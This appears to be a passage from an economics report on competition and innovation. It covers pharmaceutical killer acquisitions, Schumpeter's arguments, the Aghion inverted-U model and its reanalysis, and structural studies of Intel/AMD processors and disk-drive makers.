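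The difference came from projects that stopped completely. When Cunningham and colleagues excluded drugs that had no further development after the purchase, the difference disappeared. They found no sign that buyers merely developed competing drugs more slowly.

"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3 percent of all acquisitions in its sample were meant to end the acquired project. This assumes that some purchases of drugs overlapping with the buyer's own had no chance of leading to development, and that the rest were developed at the same rate as non-overlapping purchases. The estimate rises to 7.4 percent if the comparison is with drugs that nobody acquired. These estimates amount to 46 to 63 acquisitions a year. The effect on the industry is smaller than those numbers may suggest, because most projects show no development in a given year anyway. If overlapping drugs had progressed at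 the same rate as drugs that were never acquired, about 13 more projects a year would have continued, an increase of roughly 4 percent.

### Did the buyers mean to stop competition?

A company that already works on similar drugs may be quicker to recognize a failure. EI's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an economic consultancy's commentary, raises this objection and calls the evidence "strong suggestive, but not definitive". Cunningham and colleagues argue that overlapping buyers are unlikely to buy bad drugs by mistake because they know the science and the market. This partly supports the objection, since the same knowledge could help those buyers spot problems after the purchase.

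Two other findings are harder to explain this way. The drop in development was concentrated in markets with few existing drugs, where a monopolist has more to lose from a new one. In those markets, overlapping projects were 36 percent less likely to continue than other acquired projects, while there was no significant difference in more competitive markets. It isn't obvious why expertise would matter only where competition is weak, although the statistical evidence that the two kinds of market differ is only moderate.

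The second finding is that overlapping purchases clustered just below the deal size above which companies must notify the FTC before a purchase, while other purchases did not. Only 1.8 percent of drugs in deals just below this threshold reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up threshold and found no significant gap around it. These results suggest that some buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny.

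Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether buyers acquired companies for their scientists or technology rather than to stop their drugs. Only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and their patenting fell by about 30 percent afterward. The buyers' later drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that some companies bought drugs to stop their development, but how often this happened is much less certain.

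Consultants working for the European Commission reached a similar position. They found 89 deals between 2014 and 2018 that led to a discontinued drug and may have deserved scrutiny, according to MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024). Making Pharma Industry's *The impact of killer acquisitions on the development of new drugs* puts the number at 92, out of 183 deals after which development of at least one drug stopped. These cases are suspicious, but the consultants did not establish the buyers' motives.

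Even purchases that end projects could encourage invention, if start-ups hope to sell to an incumbent. In the model in *Creative Destruction and Productive Preemption* (Norbäck, Persson and Svensson, 2011), incumbents are more likely to buy better inventions, and their preemptive purchases stimulate innovation. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this is possible, but only if the entrepreneur is paid more than the project was already worth. They add that start-ups might develop close copies of existing drugs, since incumbents most want to stop those projects.

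### What the theories predict

The predictions below treat obtaining an invention and using or selling it as separate decisions. They concern whether a monopolist releases an invention at all, though a rival close to launching its own version can also affect when the monopolist releases it.

| Type of monopoly | Innovation | Incentive to invent or buy it | What happens once the monopolist has it |
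|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Cheaper production method | Usually weaker than a competitive inventor's if nobody can copy it | Uses it, unless switching would interrupt very profitable sales |
| Secure | Different new product | Can be stronger than a newcomer's | Sells a good product but may withhold a poor one |
| Secure | Higher-quality product | No stronger than a newcomer's, according to Moresi and Schwartz | Sells it if it adds to total profit |
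| Contested | Modest improvement, biggest spender wins | Stronger than the entrant's | Uses it |
| Contested | Modest improvement, uncertain success | Stronger than the entrant's only if the entrant is likely to succeed | Uses it |
| Contested | Drastic innovation, biggest spender wins | Equal to the entrant's | Uses it |
| Contested | Drastic innovation, uncertain success | Weaker than the entrant's but stronger than a secure monopolist's | Uses it |
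| Contested | Technology worse than its own | Can be stronger than the entrant's | Shelves it |
| Contested | Rival's unfinished project | Can be strong enough to buy out the rival | Finishes it if the remaining cost is low, and otherwise may end it |

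## Schumpeter's argument and the inverted-U between competition and innovation

The replacement and efficiency effects both start from a firm that is alone in its market, but most firms already have rivals. For them, the question is whether tougher competition speeds up or slows innovation. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1942) mainly attacked the textbook ideal of perfect competition, in which many small firms sell identical products at cost and anyone can enter at once. An innovator in such a market has no protection from imitators, whereas Arrow's competitive inventor has exclusive rights. Schumpeter is nonetheless usually cited for the view that tougher competition slows innovation.

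### Reward, finance and size

Schumpeter gives several reasons why firms with market power innovate, and they don't all require a monopoly.

The best-known argument is that if competitors will copy a new product immediately, the innovator can expect no profit from it and has no reason to pay for the research. Schumpeter thought that new products and methods were hardly conceivable under such conditions. The profit need not be likely, because a few spectacular successes are enough to attract everyone else. Even in the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have justified the investment.

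This argument requires the innovator to have the new product to itself for a while, but not to have a monopoly over the old one. Schumpeter lists patents, secrecy and long-term contracts as ways to protect this period, and argues that restrictive pricing or spare capacity can serve the same purpose where a patent would not work. He compares such restrictions to brakes, which let people drive faster than they otherwise would.

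Another argument is that current profit pays for research. Schumpeter suggests that high prices may be the easiest way to raise money for investment, and that a monopoly may have better financial standing than competing firms would. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that this assumes financial markets work badly. Otherwise a firm with a good idea could borrow the money or sell a stake to a venture capitalist. Nicastro (2026), in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, replies that creditors know too little about truly novel technologies to judge what they will earn. That seems plausible, and some evidence from American cartels supports it. But the firm could also get the cash from an unrelated business or a patient investor.

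A larger firm can also spread the cost of research over more sales. If $10 million of research saves $1 a unit, it pays for a firm that sells 20 million units but not for one that sells 5 million. A large exporter with ten rivals may sell more than a monopolist in a small country, and a monopolist that restricts output to keep prices high gives up some of this advantage. An inventor without large sales can also earn back the cost of research by licensing the invention, as Arrow's competitive inventor does. Schumpeter puts more weight on large firms' superior management and organization than on their volume, and adds that size is neither necessary nor sufficient for that superiority.

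### What Schumpeter thought of monopoly itself

Schumpeter's argument is mainly about what this report calls a contested monopoly, rather than a secure one. He thought that long-lasting monopolies were extremely rare without government support. Outside public utilities, he argued, a single seller could generally keep its position for decades only if it did not behave like a monopolist, because it faced competition from new products and technologies. That competition "disciplines before it attacks", so it affects even a firm that has no current rivals in its field.

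Schumpeter's main example is the Aluminum Company of America, the country's only producer of the basic metal. Between 1890 and 1929 the metal's price fell by 88 percent and the company's output grew from 30 to 103,400 metric tons, although its patent protection ended in 1909. Schumpeter fairly complains that critics assume many competing firms would have done as well, but one company's record can't show that they would have done worse. Another favorite example is the American car industry, where three companies made more than 80 percent of sales. They competed with one another, and any failure to improve their cars would have brought in new competitors.

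Schumpeter also denied that large firms delay new methods to protect the value of their old equipment. He argued that a new machine is usually one in a series of improvements, so a sensible manager may skip it and wait for a later one. The manager of a state-owned factory would do the same. This reason for delaying adoption has nothing to do with monopoly.

Schumpeter does not defend every monopoly. He accepts that it is easy to find monopolies that have become complacent, and that a cartel covering the whole economy might stop all progress.

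### From two opposing claims to a curve

Later economists turned the reward argument into formal models, in which tougher competition cuts the innovator's profit and so reduces research. Early studies tended to find less innovation in more competitive industries, but two influential British studies of the 1990s found more. These findings could both be right if innovation first rises and then falls with competition, the pattern that the economist Frederic Scherer found among large American firms in 1967. Griffith and Van Reenen also credit a neglected 1976 model by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz, in which firms race for a patent and moderate rivalry produces the most effort.

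*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) reports the same rise and fall in British data and presents a model to explain it. Economists call the pattern an *inverted-U*.

### How the model works

Each industry in the model has two firms that make the same product. An innovation lowers a firm's cost by a fixed proportion, which is half in the example below. Customers spend $1 a year on the product whatever its price.

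If one firm is a step ahead, it sets its price at the other firm's cost, makes all the sales and keeps 50 cents of the dollar as profit, while the laggard earns nothing. If the firms are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete. Under all-out competition, the price falls to cost and both earn nothing. If they collude fully, they earn 25 cents each.

Aghion and colleagues assume that no firm can get more than one step ahead. If a leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none. All research comes from level firms trying to get ahead and laggards trying to catch up.

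Competition affects these two kinds of firm in opposite ways:

- A level firm wants to escape a rival that is holding down its profit. Under full collusion, moving ahead raises its profit from 25 to 50 cents. Under all-out competition, it raises its profit from zero to 50 cents. The *escape-competition effect* is this stronger incentive for level rivals when competition has cut their current profit.
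- A laggard earns nothing now and will have to share the market once it catches up. Under full collusion, catching up is worth 25 cents a year. Under all-out competition, it is worth nothing until the firm can also pull ahead. The *Schumpeterian effect* is this weaker incentive when competition cuts the profit that an innovator can expect afterwards.

The escape-competition effect is close to Arrow's replacement effect, since in both cases a firm with less profit to lose gains more by innovating.

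### The equations

Let π be the leader's yearly profit and *d* the level of competition. A level firm earns (1 − *d*)π, so *d* is 0.5 under full collusion and 1 under all-out competition. A level firm makes *n* innovations a year on average, and a laggard's own research succeeds at rate *m*. Research that succeeds at rate *n* costs *n*²/2, so each further increase in speed costs more than the last. A laggard can also copy the leader for free, at rate *h*.

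Each firm does research until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If firms give future profits the same weight as current ones, this leads to two conditions:

level firm: *n*²/2 + *hn* = *d*π

laggard: *m*²/2 + (*h* + *n*)*m* = (1 − *d*)π + *n*²/2

The right side of the level firm's condition is its gain in profit from moving ahead, which rises with competition. The laggard's condition has the profit of a level firm on the right, which falls with competition, plus the value of being in a position to pull ahead next. This last term is why a laggard still does some research when level firms earn nothing. Solving the conditions gives:

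*n* = √(*h*² + 2*d*π) − *h*

*m* = √(*h*² + *n*² + 2π) − *h* − *n*

An industry also moves back and forth between the two states. Two level firms are both trying to get ahead, so a level industry acquires a leader at rate 2*n*. The laggard then catches up at rate *m* + *h*. Over a long period an industry must become level as often as it stops being level, so the share of time it spends with a leader is:

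share of time with a leader = 2*n* / (2*n* + *m* + *h*)

The average number of innovations a year, counting both kinds of move, is:

*I* = 4*n*(*m* + *h*) / (2*n* + *m* + *h*)

Exactly half of these moves are laggards catching up with technology the leader already has. The technological frontier therefore advances at half of *I*, and the curve has the same shape whether it plots *I* or the frontier's rate of advance.

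### Innovation at three levels of competition

The table uses a leader's profit of 0.5 and a copying rate of 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented.

| | Full collusion (*d* = 0.5) | Some competition (*d* = 0.7) | All-out competition (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's profit | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Level firm's profit gain from moving ahead | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Laggard's profit gain from catching up | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
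| Innovations a year by each level firm (*n*) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Innovations a year by a laggard's own research (*m*) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Share of time with a leader | 58% | 66% | 73% |
| Average innovations a year (*I*) | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls. The fall occurs because competition changes how much time industries spend with a leader, as well as firms' incentives. If industries still spent 58 percent of their time with a leader, the opposing incentives alone would raise average innovation to about 0.94 under all-out competition. Instead, it falls to 0.79 because level firms pull ahead quickly and laggards catch up slowly. The typical industry therefore has a leader that does no research and a laggard that has little reason to do any. Under collusion, industries spend more time level, which is when extra competition increases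 innovation.

The shape depends on how easily firms can copy their rivals. With no free copying, the same calculation gives a steady decline, from 0.76 innovations a year under full collusion to 0.69 under all-out competition. With a copying rate of 1 a year, it gives a steady rise from 0.66 to 0.93, because easy copying keeps firms technologically level and the escape-competition effect therefore dominates at every level of competition. Aghion and colleagues prove that the model can produce a steady decline, a steady rise or an inverted-U.

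When the model produces an inverted-U, the curve is shallow. In the example, the best level of competition yields only about 2 percent more innovation than the worst. The equations imply that innovation under full collusion is at most about 9 percent below the peak, whatever the leader's profit. If innovation in a real industry varies much more than this with competition, most of the variation must come from something outside this simple version of the model.

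### The British test

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 broad industries, from 1973 to 1994. Some industries lacked enough data in some years, which left 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per company, weighted by citations.

Their measure of competition is one minus the Lerner index, so a higher number means more competition. They estimated each company's margin from its accounts by subtracting a charge for capital from operating profit and dividing the result by sales, then averaged the margins of all listed companies in the industry. The least competitive observation is office and computing machinery in 1973, with an average margin of 13 percent, which gives a score of 0.87. The most competitive is motor vehicles in 1982, with an average margin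 below 1 percent. The median score is 0.95.

They fitted a curve that could rise, fall or do both, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in a given year. Griffith and Van Reenen say that innovation rises as the competition measure increases from 0.87, levels off at around 0.95, and then falls. The published coefficients put the peak at 0.947, a margin of about 5 percent. They also imply that an industry would produce about 70 percent fewer weighted patents at 0.87 than at the peak, and about 31 percent fewer at 0.99. This curve is far steeper than any the simple model can produce, so the model may explain the direction of the effects but not their size.

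To guard against reverse causation, Aghion and colleagues used three sets of policy changes that altered competition:

- The Thatcher government's privatizations, including those of steel in 1987 and telecommunications in 1984.
- The European Single Market program of 1988, which removed trade barriers and affected some industries much more than others.
- Remedies that followed investigations by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority, in industries such as brewing, razors and car parts.

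These changes reached different industries at different times, so researchers can compare an industry that had just been opened up with others that had not. The team used these outside causes, which economists call *instruments*, and data on the same industries in the United States and France to predict competition. It then controlled for the part of competition that these factors did not predict. The curve barely changed, with its peak moving only to 0.94. This makes it less likely that innovation was driving competition, although a government may well choose to privatize or investigate an industry partly because of how it is performing.

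The model also makes two predictions that don't follow from the inverted-U alone. The first is that companies in more competitive industries should be further apart technologically, because level firms innovate to pull ahead while laggards stay behind, even though tough competition might be expected to drive the weakest companies out. The researchers measured how far the average company's productivity was below that of the best company in its industry, and found a larger gap where competition was tougher. The second prediction is that the curve should be steeper in industries where companies are technologically close, and they found this too. These results are the best evidence for the model's mechanism, as opposed to just the shape of the curve.

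### The same data, analyzed again

Much of the later criticism concerns this one set of British data. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, suspected that the relationship changed in 1982, when the United States created a special appeals court for patent cases, which could matter because the British companies' patents in the data are American. Correa found that more competition went with more innovation from 1973 to 1982, but found no relationship after 1982. Neither period showed an inverted-U.

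After Aghion and Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, the statistician Andrew Gelman remarked in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the points on the inverted-U paper's main graph looked like a curve that flattens out, not one that turns down. The fitted curve was a quadratic, which has to turn down somewhere if its slope is decreasing.

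Gelman then downloaded the data and tried several alternatives, described in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). The original method treats patents as simple counts and understates how much they vary. When Gelman corrected this in the version without industry differences, the margin of error tripled and the bend in the curve was no longer distinguishable from zero. With industry differences included, the bend was clear again. Gelman also fitted two straight lines joined by a smooth hinge, which lets innovation keep rising, level off or fall. *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025) reports a probability of over 99 percent that the curve rises and then falls.

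That figure assumes the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman writes that fitting each industry separately would not show an inverted-U, because the data are too sparse and erratic. Aghion and colleagues fitted separate curves for the four industries with the most innovation and reported "part or all of an inverted-U shape" in each. But part of an inverted-U can be just a rise or just a fall, so this is weak support for a common curve.

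Gelman's larger doubts are about what the data measure. Furniture makers had surprisingly many patents, while electricity and gas companies had none for several years and then suddenly had a lot. There are few observations at the highest levels of competition, so the downward slope depends on how patents were counted in a couple of industries. The sample is also odd because it consists of companies with names beginning with A to L plus all large research spenders. Gelman also objects that the analysis compares competition with patents in the same year, although research takes time. That objection is less damaging because the original paper found the same shape using averages over five years. Using research spending instead of patents also gave an inverted-U, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

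The inverted-U is therefore a real pattern in this dataset, at least if all industries share the same curve, but it is less certain that innovation follows that pattern.

### Other countries

Studies of American firms have found negative, positive and inverted-U relationships between competition and innovation. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied listed manufacturers, using changes in exchange rates as the outside influence on competition. A stronger dollar, for example, makes imports cheaper, which puts pressure on domestic firms. Tougher competition went with slightly fewer weighted patents. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, studied American manufacturing industries over more than two decades and found faster progress in the more competitive ones, whether they measured it by patents or productivity growth.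 Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found an inverted-U using several measures of innovation.

Hashmi attributes the difference from Britain to British rivals being technologically closer together. In a version of the model that allows a leader to get more than one step ahead, the relationship can be negative when rivals are far apart and an inverted-U when they are close. Hashmi found that rivals in British industries were closer together, but accepted that differences in the data could also explain the result. The technology gap can't explain why the American studies disagree with each other, which suggests that the choice of measures and methods matters at least as much as the country.

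Pilar Beneito and two colleagues found in 2017 that competition increased innovation in Spain, according to a survey by Griffith and Van Reenen. Beneito and her colleagues changed the model so that a laggard can go bankrupt. Tough competition then gives the laggard a reason to innovate that the original model leaves out, because a firm that fails to catch up may not survive. This added incentive can cancel the Schumpeterian effect. The survey also lists studies that support the inverted-U in France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa, and others that cast doubt on it in Sweden and Japan.

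Cavenaile and colleagues also offer the strongest recent case for Schumpeter's side. Their model has several large firms and many small ones in each industry, and they fitted it to American data from 1976 to 2004, when profit margins rose. They then simulated what would have happened if competition from small firms had stayed at its early level. Lower prices would have made people 4.1 percent better off, but economic growth would have been about a fifth slower, leaving people 7.6 percent worse off overall. These results are reliable only if the model correctly describes why firms innovate. They also concern large firms that compete with each other, and the researchers attribute most of the rise in margins to weaker competition from small firms, not to weaker competition among large ones.

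Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted-U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relationship is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the first conclusion is not independent. The second is easier to accept because it fits the Spanish results, Correa's earlier period and one of the American studies, and a straight line fitted to the original British data would also slope upward. Both conclusions can be true if most industries are on the rising side of the curve or near its top. The estimate of the peak's exact location deserves little confidence, since it comes from a single country and depends on accounting margins.

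### Is monopoly at the left end of the curve?

The inverted-U doesn't rank market types by innovation, though many people read it that way, with monopoly at the low left end, a few large firms near the top and perfect competition at the low right end. Nicastro, for example, cites the research as showing that innovation tends to be lower under "absolute monopoly" than under oligopoly, which may be true but doesn't follow from the curve.

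The British data stop at an average margin of 13 percent. Each observation averages the listed companies in a broad industry, so even a company alone in its market would be mixed in with others. Applying the curve to a monopolist means extending it well beyond the data, which gives absurd results. The monopolist in the earlier examples charged $80 for a product that cost $60 to make, a margin of 25 percent. The fitted curve implies that an industry with this margin would produce about 1/2,800 as many patents as it would at the curve's peak. AT&T's Bell Labs is a clear counterexample to that as a general prediction.

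Competition authorities use a more modest version of the same reading. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Kai-Uwe Kühn, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, who argued that the most controversial mergers happen in markets with little competition, where reducing competition further should reduce innovation. This inference is reasonable when a merger leaves several firms in the market, but much weaker when it leaves only one.

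The model doesn't contain a monopoly either. Its least competitive case is two level firms that collude fully on price but still race each other in research. Before an innovation, they earn 25 cents each. Afterwards, the leader earns 50 cents and the laggard nothing, so their combined profit is unchanged. The innovator's whole gain is *business stealing*, the part of a firm's gain that it takes from rivals rather than creates.

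The leader is closer to a monopolist because it makes all the sales, but a laggard one step behind limits the price it can charge. The leader does no research only because Aghion and colleagues assume that it cannot get further ahead, so its lack of research is not evidence about how monopolists behave.

Suppose instead that one owner buys both level firms. Customers in the model spend $1 whatever the price, so the owner would keep raising the price unless something stopped it. Its incentive to innovate depends on what limits the price. If regulators always held the price at twice the cost, the owner would earn 50 cents both before and after halving its cost, and would gain nothing. If a foreign product kept the price at its old level, halving the cost would raise the owner's profit from 50 to 75 cents. That 25-cent gain is the same as each colluding firm gains by moving ahead.

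## Microprocessors and disk drives: estimates from two industries

Few industries contain both a monopoly and a competitive market for the same product, so researchers can seldom compare the two directly. Some economists instead model how the firms and customers in one industry make decisions, and set the model's parameters so that it reproduces what happened. They then change the number of firms, for example by removing a rival, and solve the model again to calculate how the industry would have developed. Economists call the result a *structural estimate*.

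Researchers who can't see what a unit costs to make can infer it from prices and sales, but the result depends on how they assume the firms behave. Suppose two identical firms together sell 30 units a year at $70, and past price changes show that each $1 increase reduces their combined annual sales by one unit. If each firm chooses its output to maximize its own profit, taking the other's output as given, the unit cost must be $55, because at any other cost the firms would have chosen different amounts. A monopolist with that cost would charge $77.50. But if the firms compete the price down to cost, the unit cost must be $70, and a monopolist would charge $85. The same data therefore imply that a monopolist would raise the price by either $7.50 or $15.

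Published models are much larger, and it is often hard to tell which facts drive a result. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Sample Statistics* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2015) proposes a way to measure how far an estimate would move if a particular feature of the data changed. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that researchers often show the data could settle a question under weak assumptions, then use a method that needs stronger ones.

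### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the processors in personal computers from 1993 to 2004. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) made about 95 percent of them. The industry suits the question because benchmark tests measure a chip's speed directly, so researchers can track innovation without counting patents. Speeds doubled roughly every seven quarters.

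In the model, customers decide each quarter whether to buy a new chip or keep the one they own, and firms set prices and research budgets. If a firm's research succeeds, its chip becomes 20 percent faster. Spending more on research raises the chance of success, with diminishing returns. Catching up is easier than extending a lead. Customers and firms both plan ahead, so customers may wait for a better chip, and firms take into account that someone who buys today probably won't buy again soon.

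Goettler and Gordon took production costs from industry data. They chose seven other numbers, such as customers' taste for speed and the productivity of each firm's research, to fit their model to 15 features of the data. In the model, customers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally fast AMD one, and a dollar of AMD's research achieves nearly twice as much as a dollar of Intel's.

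The table compares the simulated industry with three alternatives. The yearly gains in speed follow from the published rates of innovation. Customers' benefit is what the chips are worth to them minus what they pay. The social planner is an imaginary owner who maximizes the combined benefit to firms and customers.

| | Yearly gain in speed of the best chip | Average price | Customers' benefit per year |
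|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 55% | $194 | $298 billion |
| Intel and an identical rival | 44% | $147 | $301 billion |
| Intel alone | 58% | $297 | $286 billion |
| Social planner | 88% | $44 | $403 billion |

Without AMD, innovation would be 4.2 percent faster, but prices would be about 50 percent higher and customers would be $12 billion a year worse off. After ten years, Intel's best chip would be about 20 percent faster than the best chip available if AMD had stayed in the market. Intel alone would spend about twice as much on research as the two firms together, so most of the extra spending would achieve little. Intel's profit would rise by more than customers would lose, so the combined benefit to firms and customers would be about 1 percent higher under monopoly.

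A stronger rival slows innovation further. When Intel faces an identical rival, price competition is so intense that neither firm earns much from a better chip. Schumpeter argued that competition discourages innovation by reducing the innovator's reward, and here that effect outweighs the incentive to get ahead of the rival.

Goettler and Gordon also simulated what would happen if AMD could sell to only part of the market. AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out by rewarding computer makers that used only Intel chips, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. In the simulation, innovation is fastest when AMD is shut out of half the market, 4.8 percent faster than with open competition. Customers do best when AMD is shut out of 40 percent of the market, but they gain only slightly.

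That last result is fragile. *Durable Goods Oligopoly with Innovation* (Goettler and Gordon, 2008), an earlier draft, reports that shutting AMD out of 30 percent of the market would slow innovation by 1.4 percent and leave customers worse off. Both the draft and the published paper find that Intel would innovate faster as a monopolist, so that finding survived changes to the model.

The number of firms didn't change during the period, so the data contain no direct evidence of how Intel would behave without AMD. The estimate comes entirely from the model, which a formal statistical test rejects as an exact description of the industry, as such tests usually do. In the model, each firm sells only one chip at a time and no new firm can enter, so Intel without AMD is a secure monopolist. The 4.2 percent gap is small enough that modest errors could change its sign. The evidence better supports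 the weaker conclusion that losing AMD would not have slowed Intel much.

### Competing with chips already sold

The explanation for Intel's faster pace is that processors don't wear out. By 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Once most people own a good processor, a monopolist with nothing better to offer has few customers left, so unlike the monopolist in Arrow's argument, it can't keep earning its old profit. The 2008 draft describes such a firm as competing with itself.

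By these estimates, a chip that is 20 percent faster is worth about $51 to a typical customer over four years of use. Replacing the old computer causes $48 worth of trouble, and the chip costs about $45 to make, so nobody could profitably sell it to someone who already owns the previous chip. In the simulated monopoly, the average customer who upgrades gets a chip about five times as fast. By the same rough calculation, that improvement is worth around $460, which leaves room for a price near $300.

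Like a monopolist, two competing firms have to persuade people to replace their chips, but price competition passes more of an upgrade's value to the customer. A monopolist keeps more of that value, so it has a stronger reason to pay for the research.

The price data offer some support for this account. Intel charged more when its newest chips were further ahead of the chips people already owned. The model produces a relationship in the same direction but only about half as large.

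The durability of chips also changes the predictions of the inverted-U model, in which tougher competition discourages a lagging firm from catching up. Goettler and Gordon find the same effect when they simulate products that don't last and make the two firms' products more similar. When the products are durable, greater similarity makes the laggard innovate more. The leader also keeps innovating, because it has to improve on the chips it has already sold.

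### When two firms innovate faster than one

Goettler and Gordon changed the model's numbers to see when competition would come out ahead, using two equally capable firms. They found several such cases:

- **Many first-time buyers.** The model adds new buyers equal to 2.6 percent of the market each quarter, based on the growth of computer ownership in American homes. If they arrive faster, a monopolist can sell to them without improving its chip much, so its innovation slows. Two firms speed up, because they have more customers to win from each other.
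- **A strong taste for quality.** Innovation rises in both kinds of market when customers care more about speed and less about price, but it rises more with two firms. The estimates for processors are far from the point where the two firms would overtake the monopolist.
- **Moderate spillovers.** A spillover is the help that a lagging firm gets from the leader's progress. With as much as the model estimates for processors, losing the lead costs a firm little, so neither fights hard to keep it. With none, the laggard eventually gives up and the leader relaxes. At 40 percent of the estimated level, both keep fighting, and they innovate about 11 percent faster than a monopolist.

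Two firms also innovate faster if their products are such close substitutes that both firms barely survive. If the products were slightly closer substitutes, one firm would give up. The result for Intel therefore depends on a particular combination of features, and a fast-growing market could reverse it even if the product lasts.

### Renting instead of selling

A monopolist that rents out its product doesn't have to persuade its customers to buy again, because they keep paying whether or not the product improves. Suppose a product that never wears out is worth $100 a year to its user, and a better version would be worth $130. If the user has bought the old version, the monopolist earns nothing more until it can offer the better one, for which it can charge an extra $30 a year. If the user rents, the monopolist earns $100 a year without improving the product and $130 if it does.

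That may look like a much weaker reason to improve, but the monopolist gains $30 a year in both cases. A firm that could raise the rent freely and cared only about profit would have the same incentive whether it rented or sold. Renting weakens the incentive when those conditions don't hold, or when a launch is disruptive:

- If the rent is fixed, the firm earns nothing extra from existing customers by improving the product, though it may attract new ones.
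- If switching to the better version stops service for six months, the renting firm loses $50 in rent. A firm that has already sold the old version to everyone has no such income to interrupt.
- If managers prefer a quiet life, steady rent lets them have one. A firm that has sold to everyone and stops improving soon runs out of revenue.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, firms only sell chips, but some of the simulations are still relevant. When chips wear out faster, the monopolist innovates less because customers come back even if the new chip is no better. Competing firms slow down even more, so faster wear doesn't make them more innovative than the monopolist.

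In another simulation, the monopolist innovated slightly less than Intel and AMD together. The simulated firms set prices as if today's sales had no effect on future demand, and this cut the monopolist's innovation by 30 percent. Firms that rent out their products are in a similar position, because renting doesn't reduce future demand the way selling a lasting product does. The simulated firms still sold their chips, so the comparison with renting is loose, but it suggests that the Intel result may not carry over to products people pay for monthly, such as AI models sold by subscription.

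### Why established disk-drive makers were late

The replacement effect is easier to see in disk drives. Drives went through several generations, each with smaller disks than the last. Manufacturers largely agreed on which size would come next, so they differed mainly in whether and when they released it. The evidence therefore concerns the release of new products more than their invention.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studied the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. The "innovator's dilemma" is Clayton Christensen's term for the puzzle of why successful firms often fail to adopt the technology that replaces their own. Igami's 2013 draft reports that only about half of established makers ever produced the next generation of drives, and those that did were about two years later than newcomers.

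An established firm has a reason to delay a new drive that would cannibalize sales of its old one, but it also has a reason to launch early to preempt newcomers. Its development costs could affect the timing either way, since experience may make the new drive cheaper to develop but old habits may make the change harder.

Igami separated these forces for the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers substituted one size for the other, and so how much cannibalization to expect. From these, Igami worked out production costs and the profit each type of firm would earn with any given number of competitors. The last step was to find the launch costs that best explained when firms entered, switched or left. For example, if firms pass up a launch that looks profitable, the estimated launch cost is high.

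*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* then removes one force at a time in simulations, which the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes. To remove cannibalization, Igami split every established firm into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other deciding whether to launch new ones. The gap between newcomers' and established firms' innovation rates shrank by 57 percent. To remove preemption, Igami had established firms decide as if newcomers would not respond. The number of established firms that eventually launched the new drive fell by 38 percent.

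Established firms also had lower launch costs than newcomers. This is evidence against the common explanation that old firms are too set in their ways. If habit had been the main reason for their reluctance, the model's estimate of their launch costs would have been high. Igami concludes that cannibalization accounts for at least 57 percent of the gap, despite established firms' advantages.

The result depends on some strong simplifications. In the model, firms of the same type differ only by random variation in their costs, so it leaves out the difference between a market leader and a small producer. Firms also decide in a fixed order each year, although according to the survey, changing the order made little difference to the estimated costs.

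None of these firms was a monopolist, but the simulations suggest how one might behave. When one of many drive makers launches a new drive, most of the old sales it displaces belong to other firms. A monopolist would displace only its own sales, and a secure monopolist would have no newcomer to preempt. Both differences give a monopolist reason to launch later. It could partly offset them by setting the prices of the old and new drives together, as in Chen and Schwartz's example of the street.

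### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

The disk-drive industry later shrank from about a dozen global manufacturers to three within 20 years, mostly through mergers. Reggie Murray, who founded one of the companies, told researchers that "most mergers were to kill competitors" because buying them was cheaper than competing.

In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) modeled this process from 1996 to 2016. In each period of the model, one randomly selected firm can invest in better production, offer to buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. Igami and Uetake inferred the costs of these choices from how often firms made them.

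In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake found that the relationship between the number of firms and innovation resembles a plateau. A firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Beyond three, the incentive keeps rising, though more slowly, for the most productive firms and in the early years. It is roughly flat for average firms, and often falls for the weakest firms and in the later years. Going from three firms to two and then to one therefore reduces innovation much more than earlier mergers do.

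Igami and Uetake also simulated different merger rules. Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides give the total number of innovations under each:

| Merger rule | Total innovations |
|---|---|
| Allow mergers down to one firm | 45.5 |
| Allow mergers down to two firms | 47.8 |
| Block mergers once three firms remain | 48.8 |
| Block mergers once six firms remain | 50.5 |

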